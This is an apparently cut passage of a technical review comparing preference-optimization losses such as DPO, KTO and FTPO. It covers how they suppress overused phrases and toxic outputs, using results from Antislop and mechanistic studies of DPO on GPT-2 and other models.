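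They judged NCA the best compromise between safety and general performance, although it belongs to the group that did worse in the quality comparison. Its formula may explain why. In the version that Gorbatovski and colleagues used, NCA pushes the chosen response's probability up, whatever happens to the rejected one, until $\beta$ times the chosen response's log-ratio to the reference model reaches $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Beyond that point, it pushes the probability back down. This limits displacement and excessive change, either of which could damage other abilities.

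However, the safety score counts any answer outside the six harmful categories as safe, so a model that refused every request would score 100%. The comparison also started from a model that gave harmful answers to more than 40% of the test prompts, so it tests how well the losses suppress common behavior.

The way a loss flattens out can also cause problems in safety training. *Safe at the Margins* (2025) compared supervised training, DPO and KTO on Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore. KTO learns from single responses marked as good or bad, and scores each one against a moving reference point. KTO's rewards and gradients were unstable in these runs. The researchers suspected that the reference point made the loss flatten in the wrong place, so they changed the reference point's sign in the formula.

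### Removing overused phrases

Overused phrases are easier to count than harmful answers, because a program can find them by matching text. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) built lists of words and phrases that language models use far more often than people do. In stories by Gemma 3 12B, the name "Elara" appeared about 85,000 times as often as in human writing. The team then trained models to avoid these patterns, with DPO and with a new loss, final token preference optimization (FTPO).

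Each training example stops just before a listed pattern begins. The rejected response is the pattern's first token, such as "Elara", and the chosen responses are several other tokens that would fit, such as "Nadia" and "Freya". With $z$ for logits, $r$ for the rejected token and $c$ for each alternative, the preference part of the loss is

$$L_{\text{pref}} = \frac{\sum_c t_c \log(1+e^{m-\Delta_c})}{\sum_c t_c}, \qquad \Delta_c = z_c - z_r$$

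The taper $t_c$ is 1 while the alternative is no more likely than the rejected token. It then falls in a straight line to zero at the target margin $m$:

$$t_c = \min\!\Big(1, \max\!\Big(0, \frac{m-\Delta_c}{m}\Big)\Big)$$

All the tokens share one softmax, so a difference in logits equals a difference in log-probabilities, and the contrast function is the log-probability, without a reference model. At the default $m = 2$, the loss stops pushing once an alternative is about 7.4 times as likely as the rejected token. Rejected tokens that start out rarer than this get no push, so this part of FTPO acts only on outputs that are fairly common in their context.

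The taper is less gradual than it looks because the formula divides by the sum of the tapers. It mainly shifts weight toward alternatives that still score below the rejected token. If every alternative has the same gap from the rejected token, the tapers cancel, and the downward push on that token falls from 0.88 at a gap of zero to 0.5 just short of the margin, then drops to zero.

Two further terms keep the logits near those of the original model. One penalizes the chosen and rejected logits only when they change by more than a set amount. The other penalizes any change in the logits of the rest of the vocabulary, which directly opposes side effects such as squeezing.

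Paech and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B with both losses on the same pairs, using $\beta = 0.1$ for DPO. In the next table, suppression is the reduction in how often the listed patterns appeared. GPT-5 graded writing quality out of 100, and diversity is the variety of words relative to the original model's.

| Loss | Patterns on the list | Suppression | Writing quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
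| Original model | – | 0% | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92.4% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 90.2% | 67.3 | 98 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83.4% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82.0% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO | 4,000 | 80.6% | 58.2 | 82 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81.4% | 54.6 | 74 |

FTPO and DPO differed less in suppression than in how much they damaged the writing. With the longest list of unwanted phrases, FTPO removed only two percentage points more of them than DPO, but DPO lowered writing quality by 13 points and vocabulary variety by a quarter. Even the best FTPO run left 7.6% of the original occurrences, a roughly thirteenfold reduction.

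DPO's $\beta$ setting explains part of its quality loss. When Paech and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 1.0 on a list of 1,000 patterns, DPO lost less than 1% in quality but suppressed only 74.7% of the patterns. FTPO suppressed 94.4% on the same data, also with a quality loss below 1%. FTPO therefore still suppresses more when DPO uses a better $\beta$, but this advantage can't be attributed to the link alone, because FTPO also uses several chosen tokens and the two anchoring terms.

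In an ablation that separates some of these parts, training continued until the model preferred the alternatives in 95% of cases or had used 10,000 examples.

| Version of FTPO | Suppression | Writing quality | Change in rejected logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 84.5% | 67.9 | −3.9 |
| Target margin raised from 2 to 16 | 98.2% | 19.6 | −7.0 |
| No anchor on chosen and rejected logits | 94.5% | 39.7 | −8.3 |
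| Stronger anchor on those logits | 55.9% | 69.7 | −1.5 |

With a margin of 16, the loss keeps pushing the chosen and rejected logits apart at nearly full strength. This version removed the largest number of unwanted phrases, but its text collapsed into repetitions of single words. The target margin therefore made suppression slightly weaker but kept the model usable. In the default FTPO run, the gap between chosen and rejected logits grew by about 5.2 on average. A change of that size would hardly weaken DPO's push at $\beta = 0.1$.

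In *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used ordinary preference data to measure how far each part of DPO's gradient moved the Pythia 2.8B model towards its final answers. The push against rejected responses was weak at first but gradually became dominant. The weight DPO gives each pair carried little useful information about which pairs were better, and mainly reduced overfitting by giving less weight to pairs the model had already learned. This is consistent with the link function acting as a brake on training, although the study did not measure suppression.

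FTPO also did well on Mistral Small, with 89.5% suppression. Llama 3.3 70B was more prone to repetition, so the researchers trained only its output layer, and suppression was lower, at 66.4%.

Suppressing one set of phrases can lead the model to overuse others. The training pipeline therefore generates text again with the first set blocked and adds any newly overused phrases to the list of phrases to suppress. Spreading probability over several alternatives may also help, since a single replacement name could become overused too.

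Paech and colleagues also built a sampler that suppresses exact phrases better than training does. Whenever a listed phrase appears, the sampler goes back and chooses another token. It removed all the listed patterns without lowering quality, but slowed generation by 69% to 96%. Neither method is easy to apply to insults or invented facts, which have no fixed list of opening words.

### Does training remove the source of a behavior?

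Training may stop a model from producing an output by removing the mechanism that generates it or by making the model bypass that mechanism. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined this distinction by studying how DPO reduces toxic language in GPT-2 medium, an early language model.

Each neuron in the feed-forward layers adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state, scaled by how strongly the neuron is active. A simple classifier trained on toxic comments provided a "toxic direction" in that state. Some neurons' vectors pointed in this direction and promoted swear words. Subtracting one such vector during generation made the output less toxic, which confirmed that these vectors contributed to the toxicity.

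DPO training on pairs of toxic and non-toxic text lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. Training barely changed any of the model's weights, including the toxic vectors. But small changes across many earlier neurons shifted the model's internal state so that it activated the toxic neurons less. Multiplying the input weights of just seven toxic neurons by ten raised the score back to 0.458 without changing the model's fluency.

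The outputs also show that DPO made swearing less likely without eliminating it. In three example prompts where a swear word had been the most likely next word, it still ranked third or fourth after DPO.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that the toxic neurons explain only a small part of the effect. They took four untrained-for-safety models and set the activity of selected neurons to its average level after DPO, leaving everything else as before. Changing the 256 most toxic neurons reproduced the following shares of DPO's reduction in toxicity:

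| Model | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.5% |

The rest of DPO's effect came from slight shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. Just over half of the neurons moved the model's internal state away from toxicity, and the others moved it towards toxicity by a smaller total amount. Changing only the first group matched or exceeded DPO's effect in two models and came close in the other two. Yang and colleagues conclude that training only thinly masks harmful abilities, so a disturbance almost anywhere in the network could bring them back.

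This revises the mechanism that Lee and colleagues proposed but strengthens their main conclusion, that DPO leaves the model able to produce the unwanted behavior. Both groups suspect that the penalty for moving away from the reference model keeps the changes small and scattered. If so, a loss without a reference model, such as SimPO, should make larger or more concentrated changes. Both studies used only DPO, so neither tested this. A short training run or a low learning rate could also keep the changes small under any loss.

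Yang and colleagues generated text by always taking the most likely token, so their toxicity scores are also a poor measure of rare outputs. A toxic word no longer appears in the test once another word becomes more likely, even if the toxic word would still appear in a third of random samples.

### Common and rare behaviors under different losses

A limited search found no study that varies the loss and reports suppression separately for behaviors that were common and rare before training. The experiments with gated DPO and negative preference optimization vary how quickly the gradient on unlikely text shrinks, but they measure log-probabilities, answer quality or forgetting, not how often initially common and initially rare behaviors occur after training.

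Overall suppression rates can't fill this gap, because they mostly reflect common behaviors. Suppose ten phrases each appear 1,000 times in a sample and another 1,000 phrases appear once each. A loss that eliminates the ten common phrases and leaves all the rare ones achieves 91% suppression. Similarly, we can't tell from the 99.9% overall safety score that Alami and colleagues reported whether the remaining failures are common ones that became less frequent or rare ones that training didn't affect.

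In the Antislop results, FTPO's suppression fell by nine points as the list grew from 2,000 to 8,000 patterns, while DPO's stayed almost level. A longer list includes less overused patterns, so FTPO may have been less effective on these milder cases, as its cutoff at a fixed ratio would predict. But the list ranks patterns by overuse relative to human writers, not by how often the model uses them, and the training examples changed with the list. Counting each pattern before and after training, and grouping the patterns by their original frequency, would directly test whether FTPO is less effective on phrases the model used less often.
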